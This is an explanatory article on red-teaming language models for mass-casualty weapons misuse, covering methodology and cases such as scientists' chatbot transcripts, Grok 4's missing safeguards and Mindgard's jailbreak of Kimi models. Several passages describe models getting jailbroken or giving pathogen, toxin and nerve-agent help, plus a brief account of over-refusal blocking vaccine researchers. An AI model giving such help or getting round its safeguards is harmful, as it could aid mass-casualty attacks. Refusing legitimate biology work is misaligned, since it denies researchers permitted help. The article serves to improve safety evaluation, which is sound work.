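# Informal and systematic red-teaming of language models for catastrophic misuse

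## What red-teaming for catastrophic misuse tests, and who does it

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. In tests for catastrophic misuse, people ask the model for help causing mass casualties, chiefly with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and then judge its answers. The companies that build the models, experts they hire, government institutes, journalists and hobbyists all run such tests, which can take anywhere from ten minutes to months.

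A tester might ask a chatbot how to produce a poison that could kill a crowd and get nine numbered steps in reply. That exchange raises the questions of whether the safeguards against giving users harmful help failed, whether the answer is correct and complete, and whether it lets someone do something they could not otherwise have done.

Suppose a chemist reads the nine steps and finds that the sixth describes a reaction that does not happen. The safeguards failed, but anyone who followed the answer would end up with nothing. If all nine steps are right, but the chemist recognises them from an old textbook in any university library, the reader has still gained little, especially if the real obstacle is laboratory skill. It is more worrying if the chatbot refuses the poison request but later that week helps another user who already has most of a working process. That user asks, without naming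 the product, why one stage keeps failing, and gets a correct diagnosis. Only this last exchange changed what anyone could do, but a count of refusals would not show it as a failure.

Experiments have found the same gaps. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether answers obtained by bypassing a model's safeguards are any good. Bomb instructions are hard to grade, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then attacked those refusals with eight published methods. Every method got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. The loss on a weapons question could be larger or smaller. In biology, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a benchmark in which a model's refusals poorly predicted how risky its protein sequences were. On real-world ability,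 Anthropic notes in *What is Red Teaming?*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that an attacker needs precise and reliable information across many tasks and subtasks to cause harm, so one alarming output is not enough.

Graders often conflate these questions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) separates "instruction compliance" (the model did what the request asked) from "harmful consequence" (the output could hurt someone). The paper's own labelling rule for weapons requests counts a response as harmful if it gives steps, even steps that would not work. That rule is defensible for testing safeguards, but it doesn't measure whether the answer is accurate or how useful it would be to an attacker.

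A refusal is a reply in which the model itself declines a request, as its developer trained it to. A filter is a separate program that screens requests or replies and can block either. Refusals, filters and account bans are all safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources such as web search.

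A threat model describes who might cause which harm, with what resources, and where a language model would help. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses two: people of low or moderate skill acquiring medium-impact biological or chemical weapons, and highly skilled people acquiring high-impact biological weapons. The choice matters to testers because an explanation that greatly helps a beginner may be useless to a trained virologist.

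### Which harms count, and why they are hard to test

Definitions of catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude. According to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, California's law on frontier models sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law covers harm caused in several ways, including through expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to a summary in *ANCHOR* (2026).

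The causal wording also differs, which may matter more to a tester than the number of deaths. California's wording requires the model to "materially contribute" to the harm, while Anthropic's required that the harm would not have happened without the model. A model that saves months for a competent attacker who would have succeeded anyway arguably meets California's wording but not Anthropic's. A tester could show that a case meets the stricter wording only by comparing it with what people can do without the model.

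Whichever line a tester adopts, the outputs that cross it may be very rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts, a tester who sends 500 prompts has a 99.5% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight test suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

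People also disagree about which answers are harmful. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) adopts a distinction between risks with widely agreed definitions and risks with disputed ones. Its example of a disputed risk is a question about how to build a bomb, which some people think a model may answer. The disagreement is worse in biology, because vaccine researchers and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

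Dangerous answers are also hard to verify. Nobody can responsibly check a weapon recipe by following it, so testers rely on expert opinion or on substitutes. Meta's evaluations, for instance, include tasks built around proxies for dangerous agents. Another substitute is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a common multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a lower score on it does not show that the hazardous ability is gone. Expert opinion has limits too. Wan and colleagues noticed while labelling that an annotator who can tell whether code would run may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. A tester without laboratory training may likewise accept a false chemistry procedure that is written confidently.

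Because of these difficulties, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that tests cannot yet rule out that a model has a given harmful capability.

### From an improvised question to a trial with people

The least structured test is the ad hoc query, a prompt someone chooses on the spot with no stated plan, sample or scoring rule. In a structured campaign, testers still adapt to what the model does, but the organisers fix the threat model, team, settings and scoring rules beforehand. With a fixed prompt set, testers don't adapt their requests, and every model gets the same ones. A program usually grades the responses, and the result is typically an attack success rate. Verma and colleagues compare such sets to the checks programmers rerun after each software change, and red-teaming to the search for new bugs that programmers can then write checks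 for.

In a capability evaluation, testers remove or reduce the model's refusals and measure what it can do on a dangerous task. This tests how accurate the model's help is, but reveals little about whether a member of the public could get that help. In a human trial, organisers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare their results. Of all these designs, only the human trial measures uplift directly. The glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes much the same distinctions, and adds that red-teaming findings describe the worst cases testers could provoke, which may be far from a typical user's experience.

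Practitioners often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" (drawing out a model's best performance) interchangeably. The boundary between the two proved particularly unclear at a December 2024 workshop run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that automated attacks also blur the line between red-teaming and benchmarking. A reader who finds "we red-teamed the model" in a developer's report therefore has to look at what the testers did.

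Five features make a test systematic:

1. The testers write down a threat model before they start. Without one they tend to drift towards whatever fails easily, a habit that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found in their survey of practice.
2. They have a sampling plan, which sets out which requests they will send, how often they will repeat each one, and why those requests can stand for the much larger number an attacker might try. Repeats matter because the same prompt can draw a refusal once and an answer the next time.
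3. They record the settings: the exact model version, any standing instructions to it, the tools it could use, and which safeguards were switched on.
4. They use a scoring rule whose error they know, usually because they have checked the grader against human labels.
5. They keep a record full enough for another team to repeat the test, even if the prompts and replies have to stay under lock and key.

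Much published red-teaming work is weak on scoring. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm. Wan and colleagues also ran eight graders from that literature on the same 1,040 responses. All eight agreed on 928 responses, most of which were plainly harmless, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that a human annotator had marked as harmful.

All five features come in degrees. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. The study was strong on settings and records, because the researchers assigned workers to models at random, documented the procedure at length and released the data. But they deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let the attackers rate their own success from 0 to 4. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and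 the researchers did not know what expertise each worker had. Though careful as a study of offensive and unethical output, it would have been a poor test of whether the models could help with weapons.

A systematic programme can include free exploration. Over six months in 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. They first agreed on threat models and the barriers an attacker would face, then the experts probed the model extensively, and Anthropic turned what it learned into repeatable quantitative tests. Microsoft did something similar with GPT-4. More than 20 specialists explored the raw model with no fixed list of risks, more than 50 later tested the Bing chatbot in weekly rounds, and Microsoft used their examples as starting points for larger measurement sets. Experts who explore freely can find failures that no one thought to list. Systematic testing then has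 to establish how often those failures occur and whether they matter.

### Where the term comes from and what people mean by it

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to early nineteenth-century war games, in which Prussian officers used blue pieces for their own side and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency adopted the idea in the 1980s to test the security of classified systems, and commercial computer security followed.

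Red-teaming of language models began in earnest in 2022. That February, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, in which one model wrote test questions, a second answered them and a classifier picked out the harmful answers. Anthropic published its crowdworker study the same year. In August, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4. It eventually recruited 41, in fields including chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk.

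President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A later order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not define red-teaming. It provides for classified benchmarking of models' cyber capabilities and for a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government early access to the most capable models.

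People kept discussing the 2023 executive order's definition of red-teaming after the order ended, partly because they could not agree on it. Under that definition, red teams "most often" use adversarial methods but do not have to. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* notes that this is broader than the usual meaning in security, where the purpose is to emulate an attacker. Most participants at the CSET workshop thought adversarial methods were essential, though some researchers disagree. Inie and colleagues interviewed people who attack language models and defined red-teaming differently, as a "limit-seeking activity" that calls for "an alchemist mindset" (quoted by Verma and colleagues).

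Majumdar and colleagues object to treating red-teaming mainly as a search for bad outputs from a finished model. They see that search as a small part of a broader exercise in critical thinking, which should begin before anyone builds the system and should cover the organisation around it. The objection has some merit for weapons misuse, because a model's refusal is only one of the barriers between an attacker and a catastrophe. Someone also has to ask whether monitoring would notice the attacker and whether a banned user could open another account. But a definition that covers every kind of critical scrutiny is little help in judging whether a particular test was any good. It is easier to hold a tester to the narrower definition, which is trying to make the system fail as an adversary would.

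### The testers

Developers have the best access. They can test unfinished models, switch safeguards off and look at internal logs, but they also have a product to release. The experts they bring in may share some of that access. For example, Anthropic taught its biosecurity experts to jailbreak the model and gave them an interface without the public product's monitoring.

Contractors may get a much narrower brief. In interviews reported in *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described red-teaming as simulating attacks to detect technical risks, while a risk manager saw it as moderation done in advance. One interviewee received a list of keywords, and the team discussed only what was on it, an approach that can miss risks outside the list even if it covers the list thoroughly.

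Government testers can use classified weapons knowledge that companies lack. Britain has a public institute for such testing, now called the AI Security Institute. In the United States, Google, Microsoft and other companies agreed in May 2026 to give the federal government access to models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, have no product to sell but usually depend on the developer for access. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues for opening tests to the public as well, but concedes that AI red-teaming still lacks a coherent theoretical foundation.

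Journalists and hobbyists generally test the same product that customers use, with its safeguards in place. This limits what they can learn about the underlying model, but most would-be attackers are in the same position. Few journalists or hobbyists have a laboratory or a biologist to check an answer. Inie and colleagues found that people attack language models out of curiosity, for fun, out of concern, and for professional and social reasons, none of which requires a sampling plan.

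## Informal testing with a few prompts

An informal test consists of a handful of ad hoc queries and requires little more than a chatbot account. The tester asks for something the model should refuse, follows up on the reply and saves the conversation. The tester usually also judges whether the reply was dangerous.

Some informal testers are leading experts. One evening in the summer of 2025, David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, was at home testing an unreleased chatbot for an AI company. According to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the chatbot explained how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment, then described how to release it in a public transport system. Relman said it was answering questions "that I hadn't thought to ask it". Finding such surprises is the main reason to test without a script. The company later added some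 safeguards, which Relman considered insufficient. He signed a confidentiality agreement and cannot name the chatbot, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

### What one failure proves

A successful informal test is an existence proof, a single example showing that something can happen. Suppose a developer says that its model refuses every request for help with nerve agents. One genuine transcript in which the model helps disproves that claim, however many requests the model later refuses. The same transcript is consistent with the weaker claim that the model refuses 99% of such requests, which allows for some failures. How much an informal finding matters therefore depends a good deal on what the developer claimed.

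The transcript has to be genuine. The tester should be able to show the whole conversation, unedited, with the model's name and the date. Somebody else should be able to get a similar answer, or the developer should be able to find the exchange in its logs. These checks verify that the safeguards failed, but someone who knows the subject also has to read the answer to verify that the model's help was correct.

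Even a fully verified failure doesn't show how often a model fails. One tester may get a dangerous answer on the first attempt and another on the 400th, and their transcripts could be identical. A failure also doesn't show which model is safer, since testers may spend more time on one than another. A reporter who spends three hours on one chatbot and ten minutes on its rival will probably find more problems with the first. Nor does a failure show how much the model helped, because someone reading the transcript can't tell how far the user would have got without the model.

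A handful of refusals is weak evidence that a model never helps with weapons, because the tester has tried only a few of the requests users might make. A model that answers one such request in ten would still refuse ten in a row about a third of the time. Refusals can also have mundane causes, such as the developer restricting the account after the first few questions, or a filter that blocks the whole topic and would turn away even a vaccine researcher.

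### Whether the answers would help anyone

Researchers were already drawing large conclusions from informal tests in 2023. That year, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* by Soice, Rocha, Cordova and colleagues described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students without scientific training had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens, outlined how to make such viruses, pointed to laboratory protocols and suggested paying a contractor for work the students could not do themselves. The paper concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents.

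The exercise could not support such a strong conclusion. The students did no laboratory work, so the exercise did not test whether they could follow the advice, and no comparison group spent the same hour using a search engine. It usefully showed that the chatbots of early 2023 would discuss the subject with beginners at length.

Kevin Esvelt, an MIT genetic engineer who co-wrote the paper, also helped with a separate demonstration that year. He asked ChatGPT for help assembling a pathogen that could cause mass death, and the answer was accurate, down to which raw materials to buy. He then put the unassembled biological pieces into test tubes, and a colleague carried them in a box to a White House meeting on biological risks. The test tubes are better evidence than a transcript alone because they show that someone could obtain the parts. But Esvelt, unlike the students, was a professional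 who could tell good advice from bad.

The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with the transcripts of more than a dozen conversations that Relman, Esvelt and other scientists gave The New York Times in 2026. Some of the conversations were with models that anyone could use. The table gives the four that the newspaper described most fully, with the developers' replies.

| Model and tester | What the chat contained | Developer's reply |
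|---|---|---|
| Google's Deep Research, tested by an anonymous scientist in the American Midwest | 8,000 words on making a virus that once caused a pandemic. The scientist found errors but thought it could still significantly help someone with malicious intent. | Google's newest models would no longer answer this request. |
| Google's Gemini, tested by Esvelt | Five pathogens that could harm the cattle industry, with an estimate of the economic damage from each. | Google's biology experts judged the information public and not harmful. An earlier model had produced it. |
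| Anthropic's Claude, tested by Esvelt | A recipe for a new toxin to sterilise rodents. Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily. | Plausible-sounding text is very different from what someone would need to act. |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT, tested by Esvelt | A model of how pollen would spread through the air over a large city, after the chatbot had said it would not help with this. | The example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". |

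All three companies also said that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm.

The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed ways of spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced attackers find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one. Others cited published research on the wider danger. The article doesn't tally the seven opinions or report a common set of questions. It also quotes Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, who compared a virus to a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could put one together. Palacios, like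 Kuhn, was more concerned about experienced people. If they are right, the chats matter most for a small group of capable attackers, and a threat model based on a beginner following a recipe doesn't fit this risk.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the chatbots produced the text, but they disagree about whether it was correct and whether it would be useful. The transcripts alone cannot settle either question. A trained virologist might fix the mistakes in the 8,000 words in an afternoon, while a beginner might never notice them. Google's point that the information is public doesn't settle whether the text would be useful either. A chatbot that finds scattered public information, organizes it and answers follow-up questions could save an attacker months or only an hour, and only a comparison between people working with and without the model would show which.

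The companies' replies deserve the same scrutiny as the scientists' alarm. Google's verdict came from its own experts, and all three companies have products to defend. The newspaper also has an interest, since it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Google's newer models refuse the "more serious" requests, but that isn't necessarily an admission that answering them is dangerous. A company can reasonably block more than it believes to be dangerous, and Anthropic says it does so in biology.

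Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, cites the transcripts as raising acute concern that chatbots may lower long-standing barriers to biological and toxin attacks. According to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, assessments of language models range from serious alarm to rough parity with an ordinary internet search. A dozen selected chats are compatible with either end of that range, so "may" is appropriate.

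Evidence that real people try to misuse chatbots comes from sources other than informal testing. Police in Gujarat, India, accused a physician of trying to extract the poison ricin for an attack, and an investigator said the suspect had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the information was already available online. In September 2026, Anthropic reported suspected attempts by its users to develop biological weapons. Earlier examples had generally come from research settings, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Informal testers cannot produce this kind of evidence because only the developer sees what other users ask.

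### Whether missing refusals matter

A tester who only wants to know whether a safeguard exists does not need to check how useful the model's answers are. On 9 July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 without publishing a safety report. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) contrasted this omission with Musk's own warnings about AI. Over the next two days an anonymous user tested Grok 4 on a range of dangerous subjects and published the results as *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Grok gave what looked like detailed help with fentanyl, plague bacteria and two nerve agents, and a less practical answer on nuclear weapons. It also produced extremist propaganda and instructions for suicide. The tester had avoided sophisticated jailbreaks and concluded that there were no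 safeguards to bypass.

The tester was fairly open about the test's limits. They did not try advanced biological weapons, malicious code or child safety, and warned that the safeguards might have changed since the test. They also said they had no interest in what the instructions contained, and the post does not mention a chemist checking them. The post is good evidence that Grok 4 would answer requests that other developers train their models to refuse, but some of its conclusions go further. It asserts that nothing would reasonably stop Grok from helping with advanced biological weapons, which the tester had not tried, and it bases its claim of "expert-level" quality partly on Musk's own advertising.

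It also infers that xAI had done little meaningful red-teaming. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reports that Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it was "false" that the company had run no evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Chat transcripts can't settle how much testing xAI did, because a company can test a model carefully, find that it answers dangerous requests, and release it anyway.

xAI did change the product. By 15 July the tester noticed simple keyword filters on chemical, biological and self-harm requests, though they blocked none of the methods in the post. The tester spoke to a member of xAI's safety staff the next day and saw no further change. Then xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, described a refusal policy in the model's standing instructions and filters that use a model to screen for requests about biological and chemical weapons. xAI had sent Grok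 thousands of harmful queries in six languages and used another model to grade the replies. The share answered was 0.00 for plain requests and at most 0.01 when xAI added jailbreaks.

Those figures do not contradict the July test, because they describe Grok with the later safeguards. They also do not rule out failures, since a rate printed as 0.00 can be anything below half a per cent, which would allow up to nine answers in 2,000 queries. xAI wrote its queries to show clear criminal intent, so the result is better evidence about blatant requests than ambiguous ones.

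Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about whether the findings mattered. One argued that refusals have almost nothing to do with existential risk, the risk of humanity losing its future, because the danger comes from how capable a system is. This commenter saw training a model not to produce ugly text as closer to protecting a brand. A second agreed that capability matters more, but thought that a company whose model hands out a nerve agent formula is negligent. A third pointed out that xAI itself relied on safeguards, rather than any inability of the model, to prevent chemical and biological misuse, and that xAI said Grok robustly refused harmful queries. If the safeguards did not work, xAI had failed at something basic that it was trying to do. The tester mostly accepted the first commenter's point about existential risk and worried more about suicidal users, but thought that resistance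 to jailbreaks at least makes misuse somewhat harder.

The third argument is the strongest for anyone concerned with weapons, because it uses the transcripts to test a claim that transcripts can refute. If xAI had argued that Grok knew too little chemistry to be dangerous, the missing refusals would have mattered little and the accuracy of the answers would have been decisive. The first commenter may still be right about AI systems escaping human control, which refusals hardly affect. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* similarly calls xAI's plan for preventing misuse disappointing but "much less important" than the company's other failings, since the plan is mostly relevant to a fraction of misuse risks.

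Mindgard, a British security firm, tested models whose safeguards took more effort to defeat. In September 2026 it reported getting past the protections of two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 Swarm. The models gave detailed instructions for making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations, and added further dangerous material without being asked, according to Monitor's *Kitajska umetna inteligenca dala navodila za izdelavo biološkega orožja* (2026). Moonshot opened an internal investigation. Both the Grok and Kimi results show that safeguards can fail, but Mindgard used complicated procedures that require skill or patience, whereas the Grok tester more or less just asked, as any curious user could.

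Mindgard also warned that an attacker who broke K2.6's safeguards might be able to run code on Moonshot's own computers. A security firm is well placed to judge that claim, and Moonshot can check it directly, but biologists would need to judge whether the weapon instructions would work.

Moonshot's position also differs from xAI's because the Kimi models have open weights, so anyone can download a model and run it. 송 (2026) stresses in *중국 문샷AI 키미, 탈옥에 뚫려 생물무기·암살법 내놨다…오픈웨이트라 막기 더 어렵다* that this makes misuse harder to block. Moonshot can add filters to its own service, but not to copies that other people run.

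### Where informal tests go wrong

The most common fault is selective reporting. Testers publish the conversations that alarmed them, and refusals rarely make news. The scientists shared more than a dozen chats out of an unknown total. In the comments on the Grok post, the tester said that other wordings led to similar answers and that one published example was chosen partly because it was short. None of this is dishonest, and a striking example does prove that a model can give an alarming answer, but readers are mistaken if they take it as typical.

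A related problem is the missing count of attempts. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a model fails constantly or failed once in many tries. The tester can't reconstruct the count afterwards, because people forget the refusals between successes.

Many informal reports also leave out the model's version or settings. When The New York Times asked Claude about a microbe that attacks crops, the current version refused certain questions and suggested switching to an earlier version, which then discussed the conditions in which the microbe does the most damage. Anthropic said it offered the switch on purpose, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. A report that omitted the version could accurately have said either that Claude refused or that it answered. Settings can matter as much as versions. In its evaluation of Kimi K3's hacking ability, the US standards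 agency NIST states that the evaluators disabled safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full ability, and that the public versions have those safeguards on. A reader who missed this would greatly overestimate what an ordinary user can get from those models.

Few informal testers compare the chatbot's answers with the results of a web search. The comparison is especially difficult when the chatbot can search the web itself, as Grok did before answering some of the weapons requests. Its answer may then be largely a summary of pages the user could have found, and the tester has to work out what the model added.

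The grader's expertise also matters, because a confident but false procedure can fool someone without laboratory training. The Grok post cites exact temperatures and reaction times as a sign of how serious the answers were, but they show this only if they are correct. Experts can also be fooled outside their own field. A virologist can judge a method for growing a virus, but may know little about how particles travel through the air over a city.

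### Cheap improvements, in order

The easiest way to improve informal testing is to log every attempt, including refusals, error messages and questions the tester regrets asking. Each entry should include the date, the exact model version, whether web search and other tools were on, the full prompt and the full reply. With a log, a tester can report that "the chatbot answered three of the 40 requests I made on Tuesday" instead of "the chatbot told me how to do it". Testers should keep the log somewhere secure because it may contain dangerous answers.

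The tester then repeats each request, in a new conversation each time so that earlier messages do not influence the reply. Five repeats are too few to measure precisely how often the model answers, but they will usually distinguish a model that answers nearly every time from one that answered once by chance. The two cases call for different responses from the developer.

Third, the tester pairs each dangerous request with a harmless control on a related subject, such as how a vaccine against the same disease works. If the model refuses both, the refusal suggests a broad block on the topic rather than good judgement about danger. Anthropic's admitted over-refusal in biology would show up this way. Harmless questions with known answers also give a rough idea of how often the model is wrong in that field, though its accuracy on the dangerous request may differ.

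One person can send six dangerous requests and six innocent ones five times each, 60 messages in all, in a day. Suppose the model answers four of the 30 dangerous messages, all on one subject, and 28 of the 30 innocent ones. The tester can then report a specific weakness in a model that otherwise distinguishes dangerous requests from innocent ones fairly well. But the six dangerous requests are just the ones the tester thought of, so four in 30 is not the model's failure rate for weapons requests in general.

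Expert review costs more, so the tester can send only the answers that look dangerous, plus a few harmless ones to check whether the reviewer rates everything as dangerous. It is more useful to ask the reviewer which steps are wrong, whether a beginner would notice, and who would gain anything from the answer than to ask whether it is frightening. The reviewer should also see what a competent person finds with a search engine in the same time, ideally without knowing which text came from the chatbot. An expert who already handles such material should do the searching, since a well-organised file of search results can be as hazardous as the chatbot's reply.

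Finally, the tester should tell the developer before telling the public. The developer can look up the conversation, confirm which version answered and see whether a filter failed or was never there. It can also fix the problem before an article draws attention to it. Esvelt said that Anthropic adjusted Claude's filters to refuse one agricultural threat, although the newspaper could still get answers about it from the older version. A private warning achieves less with an open-weight model, because the developer cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded. That is a reason to be even more careful about what to publish.

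## Planning and running a structured red-team campaign

Organisers of a structured campaign make most of the important decisions before testing starts. If they decide well, they can report both what the testers found and how hard they tried.

### The first expert campaigns

When OpenAI began testing GPT-4 in August 2022, its staff guessed which subjects were riskiest, based on faults in earlier models and what users were beginning to ask for, and revised that guess as results came in. According to the Frontier Model Forum, 41 outside experts had access to early versions of the model and to versions with safeguards still in development, so they could test the safeguards as well as find faults. The work lasted six or seven months. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that the early model could gather public but hard-to-find weapons information and present it in terms a non-expert could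 understand, and that its longer answers were more likely to contain errors. OpenAI responded with technical changes and stricter enforcement of its usage rules. It acknowledged that some risks remained and that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation.

In Anthropic's narrower 2023 project on biological risk, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months testing the company's model. They found that it could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though infrequently in most but not all of the areas they studied. Larger models did better. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the company concluded that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet, that the effect was probably still small, and that it might become a real danger within two to three years. Anthropic changed its training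 so that the model could better tell harmful from harmless biology, and added filters to the public product. The conclusion about speed-up rested on expert judgement because the project did not measure the model against a search engine, a comparison Anthropic listed among the experiments it still wanted to run.

Feffer and colleagues included both projects in a comparison of six red-teaming exercises, and found little agreement on how to run one. The number of rounds varied, as did the scope, from one named risk to anything "harmful". Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, while expert teams had months. Only half of the exercises produced published examples of the harmful behaviour, and none produced a full published account of the cost. All six found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but no company decided not to release its model.

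That survey dates from 2024, but Wan and colleagues found undefined harms in their 2026 review, which suggests that practice still varies. Even a single company can change how it assesses attacks. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), outside testers' attacks first had to work on several forbidden requests, and OpenAI then tried them on longer hacking tasks. Eight weeks later, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI first assessed how much forbidden behaviour an attack unlocked and then whether the model remained capable while under attack. The newer test may well be better, but readers can't directly compare the number of successful attacks on the two models.

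### Decisions before testing starts

The threat model comes first because the other choices depend on it. Organisers can specify a narrow one, such as a biology graduate working alone to grow a known pathogen, or leave the attacker vague and ask for anything alarming. Graders using a narrow threat model know whose needs an answer has to meet, but if it is too vague they disagree because each has a different attacker in mind. Anthropic's experts also specified how accurate and how frequent dangerous answers would have to be before they mattered. A vague threat model suits a new kind of language model whose faults nobody can list yet, which is why Microsoft's first look at GPT-4 was open-ended.

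Organisers then set the scope, which is the subjects, languages and products that the testers may attack. A campaign limited to one product can examine it thoroughly, but the result may not apply to another product that uses the same model with different tools and filters. A broader scope leaves less time for each area if the total hours stay the same. Organisers usually learn that a scope was too narrow when the campaign reports no problems and a public failure then occurs in an area the testers didn't examine.

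Few testers have both the subject expertise to judge a model's answers and the skill to jailbreak it. A virologist can tell whether an answer is right but may give up at the first refusal, while an experienced jailbreaker may get past the refusal but mistake nonsense for a correct answer. Anthropic taught its biologists to jailbreak, and pairing the two kinds of tester would also work. OpenAI uses the same specialist firms for successive launches, so they already know its policies and can build on old attacks. Returning teams may repeat their old ideas, so adding a few newcomers would help. Feffer and colleagues point out that a company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it usually lack the power to block one.

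Developers keep changing a model until launch, so it matters which version is tested. Testing closer to launch gives results that are more likely to apply to the released model, but leaves less time to fix problems. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, asks for a version as close as possible to the release version and another without safety filters or safety training. The organisers should freeze the version during each round. If the developer makes an unannounced repair partway through, the log will mix results from two models and the failure count won't be accurate for either.

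Planners also have to choose how much access to give testers. Testers with an ordinary customer's access need effort similar to an attacker's, while inside information helps them find weaknesses faster. OpenAI gave the four private firms testing GPT-5.6 an interface that mirrored the product and also showed how its safeguards had classified each message, which no real attacker would see. This is a good way to find faults to repair, but such testers probably need less time than an outsider would.

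Red-teamers can test a model with its safeguards on, to see what a customer could get from it, or off, to see what it can do without them and how much depends on them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, received both a likely launch version of GPT-5.5 and one with reduced refusals. OpenAI reported that CAISI found no broad increase in biological abilities relevant to national security over a version of the older GPT-5 that did not refuse. If CAISI had compared a model that refuses with one that does not, it could have mistaken the effect of refusals for a lack of ability.

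### Running the rounds

A campaign can give testers a list of specific requests to try or let them explore freely. A list makes their results comparable, but they may all miss the same danger. Free exploration can reveal unexpected dangers, though testers may wander into subjects unrelated to the threat model. Most campaigns can split their time between the two. A report full of near-identical examples suggests that the instructions were too narrow.

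A single round shows clearly how one version behaves, but several rounds let testers follow up on what they found and check the fixes. Microsoft tested the Bing chatbot in weekly rounds, each with its own priority features and risks. The team already had a list of risks from its work on GPT-4, but it still found new ones and reordered its priorities.

A campaign log, unlike a hobbyist's, needs to record the hours each tester worked, including those spent on approaches that led nowhere. Otherwise, the organisers can list the model's failures but can't say whether finding them took an afternoon or a month.

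The simplest way to grade answers is to let testers judge their own successes. They know the context, but they also have an interest in having succeeded. Alternatively, two experts who did not take part can grade each answer separately, without knowing which version of the model wrote it. Experts will sometimes disagree. In 2025 Anthropic reported that only some of its expert red-teamers saw improvements in its model's knowledge of certain aspects of weaponisation. Organisers should record such disagreements, because averaging the grades would hide how uncertain the experts are.

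A campaign can stop after a fixed number of hours, at the first serious failure, or after a period in which nobody finds anything new. Fixed hours make it easy to compare models. Stopping at the first failure saves money but leaves any others undiscovered. If testing stops when nobody finds anything new, the organisers may conclude that the model is safe when the testers are just tired. Organisers should write down their stopping rule in advance, because otherwise testing tends to end when the launch date arrives or as soon as the results look good.

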